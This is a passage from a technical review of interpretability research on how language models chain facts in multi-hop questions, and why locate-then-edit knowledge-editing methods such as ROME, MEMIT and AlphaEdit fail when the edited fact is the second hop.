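They repeated the experiment on the MLP outputs alone, found an effect at layers 17 to 21, and concluded that the second hop retrieves its fact from deeper MLPs. This evidence is weaker because they measured the answer's probability in the output of the MLP they had altered, not in the model's final prediction. If they changed only the output, as they describe, the model did no computing between the change and the measurement, and the effect might only reflect similar word vectors. In the caption of their single-hop result, however, they refer to the MLP's input instead. If they altered the input, the experiment shows that these MLPs turn the bridge entity into the answer, but not that the final prediction depends on them. Biran and colleagues' MLP readings in other models also point to the upper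 layers.

### Why the studies find the bridge entity in different places

*Hopping Too Late* places the bridge entity mainly at the end of the phrase that describes it, at layers 5 to 9 of the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues place it at the last token, about ten layers later. Much of the difference comes from which token positions each study examined. *Hopping Too Late* also reports the bridge entity at the last token in 34% to 75% of correctly answered questions. It appears there at average layers of 11 to 18 in the smaller models, which is compatible with the layers 15 to 17 that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-J.

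The order of words in the prompt probably matters too. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has already processed "spouse" when it reaches "Imagine", so it could begin the second hop at that token. In "The author of Paradiso is a citizen of", an example from Zhang and colleagues, the citizenship relation comes after "Paradiso", so the model has to carry Dante, or facts about him, forward to a later token. We should therefore expect the last token to play a larger role in such prompts. Their Barcelona prompt has a third form, "the country where Barcelona is located", in which the descriptive phrase continues after the subject token. Averaging over several forms could hide differences between them.

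Studies also use different tools to find the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) applied the logit lens at the end of the descriptive phrase in LLaMA 2 7B. It tested whether changing the prompt so that the phrase described a given person made that person's name more probable there. The signal was strongest at layer 31 when the song in the prompt was changed, and at layer 20 when the relation was changed. With Patchscopes, the bridge entity appeared near layer 9 of the same model, probably because Patchscopes can detect entities in early layers that the logit lens misses.

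*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) shows a clear effect of wording in Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent open model, using 1,302 books and other works whose authors the model can name. At the end of a prompt such as "Paradiso was written by", the author was among the logit lens's ten most probable words for 78% of the works. At the end of "The person who wrote Paradiso", in a prompt that goes on to ask where that person died, the author was among the top ten for at most 0.1% of the works at every layer from 8 to 26.

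This makes sense because the logit lens shows what the model is about to write. The word after "was written by" is the author's name, but the word after "The person who wrote Paradiso" is usually a verb, so the name's absence doesn't prove that the model hasn't identified the author. However, the wording also affects what the model can do. When the experimenters replaced the state at that token in layer 8 with the state the model forms when it reads the author's name, accuracy on 758 two-hop questions rose from 27% to 39%. So for at least some questions, the state at that token didn't represent the author in a form the second hop could use.

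### How often latent recall succeeds

Biran and colleagues chose their questions to compare successes with failures, so their samples don't show how often models succeed. Yang and colleagues tried to measure this with 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, on LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested each hop separately.

One test of the first hop takes a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Thriller" and replaces the song with "Superstition". If the model resolves the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", the name of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, should become more probable at the end of that phrase. This happened in 71% of cases in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, against 50% by chance.

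For the second hop, they changed the hidden state slightly in the direction that makes Stevie Wonder more probable and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Both tests succeeded together in 46% of cases in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. Changing the relation in the prompt instead of the song gave 38%, rising to 43% in the 70B model. Each figure is for the layer that gave the best result. Two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would succeed together in about 45% of cases (0.71 × 0.64), so the 46% adds little evidence that the model uses the bridge entity more in the prompts where it recalls it. Both tests record only the direction of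 a change, so a very small shift counts as much as a large one.

Averages also hide large differences between types of question. For questions about the anthem of a country described by its president, both tests succeeded in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and on which part of the prompt changed. Other types showed hardly any sign of latent recall.

These results are from early 2024 and concern models from 2023. More recent studies count correct answers, which is easier to interpret. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted the *MQuAKE* questions by whether the model answered the chained question and each of its single facts. From their counts one can work out how often a model succeeds when it knows every fact:

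| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 233 of 531 (44%) | 133 of 499 (27%) | 42 of 220 (19%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 609 of 1,029 (59%) | 330 of 807 (41%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

Some of these correct answers may come from shortcuts, since many *MQuAKE* questions have only a short list of possible answers. The two models also recall different facts, so their percentages are based on different sets of questions.

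The problem persists in much larger models. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They built chains of facts from Wikidata and removed those a model might answer without following every hop, such as chains whose first and last entities are directly linked in Wikidata. They kept only chains whose facts the model could state individually. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of four-hop questions.

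The same models answered all the two-hop questions when the prompt contained the facts, even with invented names and 16 decoy chains mixed in. So they can follow a chain of two facts in one pass, but they have difficulty doing so from memory. Their rates from memory overlap with those of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, although the questions are probably harder than *MQuAKE*'s. The overlap is consistent with the earlier finding that the second hop doesn't improve with size. The comparison includes only open models, so it gives no direct evidence about closed ones.

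### Longer chains

Liu and colleagues also used Patchscopes to re-examine the order of the stages in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and found that it held for two-hop questions. The bridge entity was first readable at the subject token, at about layer 4 in GPT-J and layer 5 in Llama 3 8B, and the answer was first readable at the last token, at about layers 8 and 10 respectively. This extends the staged account to GPT-J and to a dataset with more varied wording.

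This order didn't hold for longer chains. In three-hop questions, the final answer appeared at Llama 3 8B's last token by layer 4.6 on average, before the second bridge entity reached the subject token at layer 7.4. In four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers suggested by the wording, and that attention in the deeper layers selects among them.

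The early answers may be less impressive than they sound, because a question that ends in "is a citizen of" makes "the United States" a likely answer regardless of the chain. That answer would be counted as a success under Patchscopes whenever it was right. To test whether the model uses such early signals, Liu and colleagues replaced single activations with those from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

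In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject token, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the subject token mattered much more. GPT-J may therefore rely more on guessing from the wording of the question, so editing results from GPT-J may not apply to newer models. Liu and colleagues didn't test any model larger than Llama 3 8B.

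### Facts that a model has met only on their own

Upper layers may lack a fact that the lower layers have because of how the model learned it. To study this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented entities. The model saw every fact during training, but only some appeared in two-hop examples.

After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if it had seen the second fact in the second position of other chains. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained. Seeing the first fact in chains mattered much less. Without it, the model still learned to answer the questions, but later and less completely.

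The problem was in the upper layers, which lacked the second fact in a usable form. The bridge entity had formed by layer 5, and once the model had learned to generalise, the researchers could replace the entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact and still get the right answer. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Consistent with this, a linear map could predict the final hidden state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but considerably less well for two-hop questions. So learning a fact on its own does not train the upper layers to get from a bridge entity to an answer.

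Two changes to training fixed most of this. One trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, using hidden states instead of words as input. The other made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so the same weights handle both hops. Sharing weights has much the same effect as back-patching, since a bridge entity found in the first half of the pass then goes back through the weights that store the early layers' knowledge.

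A locate-then-edit update resembles the case that failed, because it also introduces the new fact only through direct prompts. The comparison is limited because an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts is much simpler than a pretrained language model, whose training data may have included a real fact in many contexts.

Experiments on larger models suggest that a model can sometimes use a newly learned fact in a two-hop chain. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on made-up facts. The models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one from pretraining. A chain with a single edited fact also combines a new fact with an old one, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, whereas ROME changes one matrix in one layer.

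## Edits to the second fact in a chain

When an editor makes Hartford the capital of Spain, the Barcelona question needs the edited fact second. The way an edit works and the order in which a model recalls a chain give a reason to expect the old answer, Madrid:

1. ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit change an MLP's output to the extent that the incoming key resembles the key of the edited subject. For this edit, that key comes from text ending in "Spain", in early layers (layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J for MEMIT and PMET, and a single layer in the same range for ROME, layer 5 in the tests below).
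2. The Barcelona question doesn't contain the word "Spain", so no token produces that key just because the model has read the name.
3. The model works out "Spain" internally, but too late for the edited layers, or in a form that gives a different key.
4. The edit therefore adds almost nothing, and the model looks up the capital as it did before, in weights that the edit left alone.

The last step assumes that something outside the edited layers can still supply "Madrid". Zhang and colleagues think that deeper MLPs do.

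The claim about where and how the model forms "Spain" is the least secure. The edited weights act on every token, so a key like Spain's could trigger the edit anywhere in the prompt if the key forms by layer 8. At GPT-J's last token the key comes too late, because the bridge entity peaks there at layers 15 to 17 under the logit lens. The timing is less clear at the subject token, "Barcelona". Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity at the subject token in the early layers of other models. Liu and colleagues repeated that kind of test on GPT-J in *Layer-Order Inversion* and could read the bridge entity there from about layer 4, which is inside the edited range.

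The argument holds there only if the state at "Barcelona" differs enough from the state at "Spain" to give a different key, even if it already carries the country. This is plausible because the state still represents a city, and its country is one property among many. The patching result for Qwen2.5-7B in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supports this indirectly, since the second hop worked better with the state for an entity's name than with the state for its description. A direct check would compare the keys at "Barcelona" and "Spain" in layers 3 to 8, as He and colleagues did for paraphrases.

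### Accuracy by position of the edit

If the argument is right, the same editor should do much better on first-hop edits, where the question names the edited subject. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET on two-hop cases from *MQuAKE*, about 300 of each kind, editing layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. They presented each case both as a question and as an unfinished sentence for the model to complete (cloze format). He and colleagues made the same comparison for ROME at layer 5, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports it for AlphaEdit on three newer models, using 300 cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 100 for each of the others.

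| Editor | Model | First-hop edit | Second-hop edit | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, question format | GPT-J | 64.29% | 2.93% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PMET, cloze format | GPT-J | 43.37% | 4.60% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ROME, layer 5 | GPT-J | 28.3% | 3.9% | He and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 9% | *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 30% | 6% | *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* |
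| AlphaEdit | Qwen3-8B | 39% | 12% | *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* |

The second-hop edit does far worse in every row. Scores aren't comparable across rows, because the studies chose and scored their cases differently.

Before any edit, the second-hop cases were not much harder than the first-hop cases. GPT-J gave the original answer to 50.62% of first-hop cases and 41.72% of second-hop cases in question format, and to 20.31% and 18.63% in cloze format. PMET's 64.29% can exceed 50.62% because the new object starts a different chain, whose second fact may be easier. The 2.93% is not evidence that the edit works occasionally, because unedited GPT-J already gives the edited answer in about 7% of *MQuAKE* cases.

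AlphaEdit's first-hop figures come from only 59 cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 23 for Llama-3-8B. On a larger set of 213 first-hop cases, AlphaEdit scored 53%, 46% and 48% on the three models, so the gap between first-hop and second-hop edits is probably wider than the table shows for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

AlphaEdit also failed when both facts in the chain had been edited, scoring 10%, 2% and 2% on the three models. This follows from the same argument. One *MQuAKE* case makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and makes Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state. A question about the head of state of Santos's country names Santos but not the United Kingdom, so it should trigger the edit to his citizenship but not the edit to the head of state. The model should then answer Elizabeth II, the head of state in the benchmark's original facts, instead of Mnangagwa.

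Another possible reason second-hop edits fail is that the model never uses the bridge entity. If it associates Barcelona directly with Madrid, no edit to a fact about Spain could change the answer. This probably happens in some cases, but suppressing the bridge entity in GPT-J lowered the probability of the answer, so the model uses it at least some of the time. Direct associations would also protect the old answer after a first-hop edit, yet PMET got 64.29% of the questions right after those edits. Cases with two edits could separate the explanations. If the model gives the head of state of Portugal, Santos's original country, it probably relied on an association with Santos. "Elizabeth II" would mean that it followed the new citizenship and then recalled the old fact about the United Kingdom.

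Second-hop edits, and last-hop edits in longer chains, also make up most of *MQuAKE*. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports that in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases in the common subset, the new object of an edited fact is also the final answer. The same was true of 241 of the 300 two-hop cases used for Qwen2.5-7B. An average over the benchmark therefore mostly reflects performance on the position where these editors are weakest. AlphaEdit averaged 19% on the 300 cases, although it got 58% of the first-hop edits right.

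### Why fine-tuning passes these questions

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ordinary fine-tuning scored 81% to 89% on the same two-hop questions that end in the edited object. It scored 76% to 80% on 25 to 40 questions of this kind from another benchmark, RippleEdits. The models can therefore give the new answer to a question that doesn't name the edited subject.

Unlike a locate-then-edit update, the fine-tuning adjusts the attention and MLP matrices in every layer, through a small added component called a LoRA, and trains the model to complete seven wordings of the fact with the new object. The change isn't tied to a key for "Spain" in an early layer, so training makes "Hartford" more likely when a prompt leads the model towards a capital, whether or not the word "Spain" appears.

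The same tests measured how much the fine-tuned models over-applied the new fact. For each edit, they included questions about other subjects with the same relation, such as the capital of France, and measured how many previously correct answers stayed correct. After fine-tuning, 42% stayed correct in Qwen2.5-7B, 26% in Llama-3-8B and 33% in Qwen3-8B. After AlphaEdit, the figures were 98%, 99% and 93%. A model that now answers "Hartford" for several countries will also answer "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Barcelona's country, without having joined two facts. The 81% to 89% is therefore weak evidence of chaining, and it is hard to tell how much of it would remain if fine-tuning left other capitals unchanged.

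AlphaEdit's near-perfect specificity and its failure on second-hop edits both come from tying the change closely to the named subject. An edit about Spain leaves the model's answer for France's capital unchanged, but it also has no effect on questions that refer to Spain without naming it.

### Questions that name the bridge entity

If this argument is right, an edit should start working once the bridge entity is written in the text. The simplest test is to ask for the edited fact directly. In the 359 second-hop cases that He and colleagues used, GPT-J gave the new object for 79.7% of direct questions after a ROME edit at layer 5, compared with 3.9% of two-hop questions. It still answered 74.9% of the questions about the unedited first fact.

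If success on the two facts were independent, the model would succeed on both in about 60% of cases (0.797 × 0.749). By the counts in *Layer-Order Inversion*, GPT-J answers only 44% of the two-hop *MQuAKE* questions whose original facts it knows. Applying that rate to the 60% gives a rough estimate of 26%, nearly seven times the observed 3.9%, so neither a failed edit nor GPT-J's general weakness at chaining explains most of the gap.

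However, a direct question removes the first hop. Chain-of-thought prompting is a better test because it keeps the whole chain and has the model write the bridge entity itself. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PMET. In their prompt's worked examples, each step is a sentence that names its subject. For example, a town hall is in the United States, and the capital of the United States is Washington. If GPT-J followed that pattern for Barcelona, it would write "The capital of Spain is", which is nearly the prompt used for the edit.

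Separate results were reported for 786 cases in which the edits fall late in the chain, including three-hop and four-hop chains and some cases with several edits.

| GPT-J on late edits | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, answering directly | 7.00% | 44.27% |
| After PMET, answering directly | 6.52% | 41.85% |
| Unedited, with written reasoning | 7.76% | 47.33% |
| After PMET, with written reasoning | 11.91% | 43.22% |

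Under direct answering, the edited model behaves almost exactly like the unedited one. The new answer is no more common than chance and the old answer is only slightly less common, as would be expected if the edit were never triggered. Among cases with early edits, by contrast, PMET reduced the rate of the old answer from 38.43% to 23.60%.

With written reasoning, PMET reached 11.91%. The edit accounts for about 4 percentage points of that after subtracting the unedited model's chance rate, compared with none under direct answering. The change is in the predicted direction but much smaller than expected from the argument.

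There are several reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Even with its original facts, GPT-J gains little from written reasoning, which raises its score on these cases from 44.27% to 47.33%. It is an older model with 6 billion parameters, and it may imitate the form of the examples while still reaching the answer the same way as before. The scores cover only the final answer, so they don't show how often GPT-J wrote the correct bridge entity. If it wrote the wrong country or went straight to a city, the text never prompted it to recall the edited fact.

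Cases with several edits are also harder, because each new fact has to take effect in turn. Across all 3,000 cases with written reasoning, PMET's accuracy fell from 22.63% with one edited fact to 7.84% with four. For the same groups, the unedited model's accuracy on the original answers rose from 36.96% to 48.51%. An edit can also fail when the subject is named. On a subset of *MQuAKE*, PMET made the new object more probable than the old one for 88.21% of the editing prompts, but making the model write the new object in the middle of a longer text is harder.

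The rate of old answers is more of a problem for the argument, because it fell only from 47.33% to 43.22%. It should have fallen much further if GPT-J had normally written "Spain" and then retrieved the edited fact. The scoring could explain part of this. Under the benchmark's usual rule, one old answer across three wordings of a question is enough to count. If Zhang and colleagues used that rule, a model that answered Hartford twice and Madrid once would still count as answering Madrid. It is also possible that GPT-J rarely wrote out the chain, or that the edit often failed in the middle of a long prompt. Grading the intermediate sentences would show which of these happened.

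### Written reasoning in a newer model

In *MQuAKE*'s tests on GPT-J, chain of thought raised ROME's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. This is a larger gain than PMET's on late edits, but it was measured over cases of every kind. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 2026 mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. The model also has a large table of learned vectors, which it looks up by the last few tokens of the text, called an n-gram. Cai and colleagues changed the vectors for n-grams that end with the subject's name and left the rest of the model fixed.

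The change can affect the computation only when one of those n-grams is in the text, whereas a change to an MLP could in principle also take effect for an entity the text doesn't name, if that entity produced a similar key. In tests on single facts, about 2% of paraphrases contained none of the altered n-grams for their fact, and these accounted for half of the paraphrase failures.

On the 3,000 *MQuAKE* cases, EngramEdit and ordinary fine-tuning had similar accuracy when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned in writing first, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method, and it led for two, three and four hops. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate sentences, which name the entities and so bring the altered vectors into use. This fits the prediction that naming the bridge entity restores an edit, but they didn't separate the cases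 by which fact was edited, so the result can't be compared with the figures for late edits in GPT-J. The model also received the edits from all the cases, some of which contradict each other, which probably lowered every method's scores.

Their comparison also included MoEEdit, a locate-then-edit method for mixture-of-experts models. It changes MLP weights after finding a target output for the subject token, so by the same argument it should also gain from written reasoning. But it was among the methods that EngramEdit beat by nearly three to one, possibly because the model chooses its own words when it writes out a step. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, MoEEdit succeeded on 99.1% of the editing prompts but only 67.1% of paraphrases, while EngramEdit succeeded on 97.0% of paraphrases. An edit may need the name to appear in the text but still fail if it also depends on the words around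 the name.

Written reasoning can also lead back to the old answer. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of editing medical knowledge, describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was edited with MEMIT on an exam question. The edited model kept its earlier line of reasoning and gave justifications that contradicted each other. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A chain of thought usually draws on many facts besides the edited one, and those still support the old conclusion. The Barcelona question has only one step before the edited fact, which makes it a favourable case for written reasoning.

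## Edits to the first fact in a chain

The question about the mayor of Spain's capital names Spain, so it triggers the edit. Even so, GPT-J answered only 28.3% of such questions correctly after a ROME edit at layer 5.

He and colleagues report that after edits to the first fact, GPT-J gave the new object for 92.5% of direct questions and answered 90.8% of the questions about the unedited second fact. The rough estimate used for second-hop edits gives an expected accuracy of about 37% here. GPT-J would therefore have made most of the mistakes with its original facts too. The edit accounts for a gap of about nine percentage points, much smaller than the gap for second-hop edits.

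### When the new bridge entity has to be ready

For "The capital of Spain is", the layers above the edit only have to carry information from the subject token to the last token that leads to "Hartford". For the mayor question, they also have to represent Hartford as a city and then look up its mayor. An edit at layer 5 of GPT-J leaves 22 layers to do this, and an edit at layer 20 leaves seven.

The last token also takes in the bridge entity at particular layers. In unedited GPT-J, suppressing the bridge entity at the last token lowered the answer's probability mainly at layers 17 to 19. An edit at layer 20 would therefore introduce Hartford after the model had already started the second hop from Madrid. The results of He et al. fit this, since accuracy on first-hop edits fell to 3.3% at layer 20, although edits at deeper layers also failed far more often on direct questions.

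Biran and colleagues found a similar mismatch in unedited models. When LLaMA 3 8B answered a two-hop question correctly, information from the subject token first reached the last token at layer 10.2 on average, after the bridge entity had become readable. When it answered incorrectly, the information arrived at layer 7.5, but the bridge entity was not readable until layer 11.9. In such a failure, the last token may have received information about the song "Imagine" before the model had identified John Lennon. The order also reversed in LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B, but not in the other three models.

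The comparison used a looser test for failed questions, which could by itself produce earlier detection layers for them. Blocking attention counted as a detection for correctly answered questions only if the model lost the right answer, but for failed questions any change in the generated text counted.

The back-patching results suggest that when the bridge entity emerges late, the remaining layers may be unable to look up the second fact. A further experiment on the eight-layer model of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports this. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the position that carries the second fact's subject, three neighbouring layers at a time. On direct questions, accuracy fell sharply when they blocked the lower layers and hardly at all when they blocked layers 6 to 8. On two-hop questions, blocking the lower layers had almost no effect.

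Work on fine-tuning also suggests that the layer where a model learns a new fact affects how the model can use it. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes models that learn "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then correctly answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, a chain in which the new fact comes first. The paper reports that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that the two locations lead to different forms of generalisation.

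An early edit therefore suits a first hop better, but the bridge entity may still form late. ROME's loss depends only on the final prediction, so the state at "Spain" doesn't have to represent Hartford by any particular layer. The change could stay in the hidden state in another form until the upper layers turn it into "Hartford", too late for the mayor question.

### Adding the bridge entity during a run

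One way to test the timing account is to put the bridge entity into the computation by hand. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, did this with two unedited GPT-2 models of about 160 and 840 million parameters. Their prompts describe an entity without naming it, as in "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". While the model processes the prompt, they add a vector for "The Great Barrier Reef" to the attention output of one layer:

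a(l) + τW_Uᵀb.

Here b is a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for each token of the name and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the transpose of the output matrix W_U runs the logit lens in reverse, from words to a hidden state. τ sets the strength of the injection. For the coral reef prompt, the injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

The table gives the average change in the probability of the right next word for each model and dataset, using the best combination found by trying every layer with strengths from 1 to 15.

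| Model | Prompts | Best layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 106 written by hand | 7 | +45% |
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 1,000 generated from templates | 6 | +424% |
| GPT-2 Large, 36 layers | 106 written by hand | 14 | +68% |
| GPT-2 Large, 36 layers | 1,000 generated from templates | 8 | +204% |

Injecting common words unrelated to the prompt usually lowered the probability of the right word, except in GPT-2 Large on the generated prompts, where it raised that probability by 3.5% to 17.6%.

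These are relative gains in probability, and some start from almost nothing. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right word an average probability of 0.086%, so even a fivefold increase leaves it below 0.5%. Individual examples can show larger gains, as when injecting "Mount Everest" into a prompt about the location of the highest peak raised "Himalayan" from 3.4% to 22.6%. But unrelated words are a weak control, because "Mount Everest" may make "Himalayan" more likely through association alone. A stronger test would be to inject a different mountain and check whether the answer changes to match. Biran and colleagues point out that the researcher must know the bridge entity in advance, so the method is more useful for diagnosis than for getting answers.

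*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* describes a later version of the experiment that measures accuracy and uses larger models. The experiment first runs the unedited model on a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Hartford", and saves the hidden state at the end of the name. It then runs a two-hop prompt and, at a single layer, replaces the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity with the saved one. It uses 200 chains from *MQuAKE* for each Qwen model and 120 for Llama-3-8B.

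| Model | No injection | Best injection | Layers where it worked best | Entity named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 2–10 | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 26% | 0–10 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 6–12 | 22% |

Injection recovered about 60% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached when the prompt named the entity. That accuracy was itself low because the test did not check whether the models knew the second facts. When the injection was at later layers, accuracy fell back towards the level without injection. A separate test in Qwen3-4B, using an invented relation, "holiday destination", showed a clearer difference between layers. Injection at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, while injection from layer 24 onwards reached at most 17%.

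The second hop also keeps reading the bridge entity across many layers. On chains that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, cutting attention to the bridge entity from layer 24 onwards left 99% of the answers correct, but cutting it from layer 22 left only 86%. In Llama-3-8B, 95% stayed correct after a cut from layer 18. The second hop therefore starts reading the bridge entity in the early-to-middle layers and stops well above them. These layers apply to the end of the descriptive phrase, so they don't contradict the narrower range of 17 to 19 at GPT-J's last token.

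### When the model answers with the new object

Even if the new bridge entity arrives in time, the model may stop there. Asked for the mayor of Spain's capital, it may answer "Hartford". He and colleagues call this overfitting to the edited knowledge, and they measure it by removing the first-hop answer from the model's output. Let C₁ be the number of two-hop questions that the model answers correctly, and C₂ the number after the removal. Then

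overfitting = (C₂ − C₁) / C₂.

The result is a share of the two-hop questions that are correct after the removal, so questions that stay wrong aren't counted. If "Hartford" ranks first and the right mayor second, the question adds one to C₂ and nothing to C₁.

| Layers edited in GPT-J | Correct before removal | Correct after removal | Gained | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 | 4 | 3.2% |
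| 5 | 85 | 121 | 36 | 29.8% |
| 10 | 69 | 113 | 44 | 38.9% |
| 20 | 28 | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 64 | 109 | 45 | 41.3% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23 | 52 | 29 | 55.8% |

For the edit at layer 5, removing the first-hop answer restores the count almost to the unedited model's. This suggests that GPT-J does worse on chained questions after this edit mostly because the new object outranks the right answer. At layer 20, the removal gains only two questions, so the low 6.7% doesn't indicate a better edit. The right answer rarely ranked just below the removed one, as one would expect if the edit came too late or didn't take effect.

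The 29.8% for a single edit at layer 5 is safer to rely on than the 55.8% for six layers. With six layers, removal gained 29 questions, fewer than the 36 at layer 5, and the percentage is higher only because C₂ fell to 52. Most of the lost answers stayed lost, so the competing object can't be the main reason for the loss. Writing the same fact into six layers also damages the model's general output. The counts don't fit He and colleagues' accuracy figures either. They report nearly equal first-hop accuracy for edits to five layers (22.5%) and six (23.3%), but 64 and 23 correct answers in this analysis.

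Removing an answer shows that the right one came next in the model's output, but not how the model arrived at it. When there are few possible answers, as with countries, the right one may come second by luck, and removal can only add correct answers. The unedited model's 3.2% is a partial baseline for this, but removing some other highly ranked word from the edited model's output would give a better one. The measure also doesn't account for probabilities, so a right answer at 40% behind a wrong one at 41% counts the same as a right answer at 1%.

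Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how edits change the probabilities of right and wrong answers to multi-hop questions. In their example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the question asks which college the founder of Microsoft attended. Before editing, GPT-J gave the new object (here the wrong answer, Steve Jobs) an average probability of 0.27% on such questions. This rose to 41.03% after ROME and 25.80% after MEMIT. ROME also raised the probability of the right answer, but only from 5.20% to 17.96%.

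Learn the Inference is an editing method based on the view that the loss editors minimise is at fault, because it rewards a direct link from the prompt to the new object. The method adds two terms when it searches for the value, so that the edited model's state at the subject, and its predictions, resemble those of an unedited model that has just read the new fact in its prompt. Combined with ROME, this cut the new object's probability on chained questions from 41.03% to 11.12%. The right answer was more likely than the new object in 69.83% of questions, up from 34.91%, but its probability slipped from 17.96% to 17.17%, so the second hop was apparently working no better. A method can therefore do much better when the two answers are compared, as they also are in He and colleagues' removal, without making the right one any more likely.

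A related fault appears when a question names the edited subject but asks about a different property. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. GPT-J may then complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On such prompts, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% after ROME, and the right answer 3.3%. One would expect this from a key that identifies the subject but not the relation.

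Wang and colleagues trace the error to attention. After the edit, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) at the last token attend too strongly to the edited subject's final token. Larger shifts in the attention weights went with a higher probability of the new object, with a correlation of 0.62. To test whether the shift causes the error, they replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten neighbouring layers with those of the original model, which reduced the new object's probability by 89.6%.

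These prompts are not chains, but the mayor question resembles them because it also names Spain and asks for something other than its capital. The remedy may work less well on the mayor question because the last token needs the new capital to find that city's mayor. Weakening that token's attention to "Spain" could remove the bridge entity along with the unwanted answer. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't settle this.

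Fine-tuned models show the same fault as models with rank-one edits. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports the errors of fine-tuned models, including some trained with CaKE, a method that adds generated practice questions, on 213 questions in which the edited fact comes first. In 25% to 56% of the errors, the model answered with the new object. For example, after training had changed the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia, a fine-tuned model gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. Other errors followed the old fact. After training had changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, the model still gave Rome as the capital of that country.

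On the same 213 questions, an experimenter can also change what the second hop receives, which is a stronger test than removing an answer. In fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the state at the bridge position with the original model's state for the new entity raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the gain depended on the right entity and not on the intervention itself. The unedited model answered 51% of the original chains, so the second hop worked about as well as usual once it received the right entity. Nobody has reported the same replacement for ROME or MEMIT in GPT-J, the setting of the overfitting counts.

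## Editing deeper layers

An early-layer edit in GPT-J works fairly well when the edited fact is the first hop of a question, but hardly at all when it is the second. Since the second hop seems to draw on deeper layers, researchers tried writing the new fact there as well. He et al. moved ROME's edit to deeper layers and then repeated it in several layers at once. Zhang et al. kept an early edit and added a deeper one computed from a two-hop prompt.

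### One edit at different depths

He and colleagues ran ROME separately at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the same 240 first-hop and 359 second-hop cases. The table gives accuracy on rephrased direct questions about the edited fact and on the two-hop questions.

| Layer edited | First-hop edit, direct question | First-hop edit, two-hop question | Second-hop edit, direct question | Second-hop edit, two-hop question |
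|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
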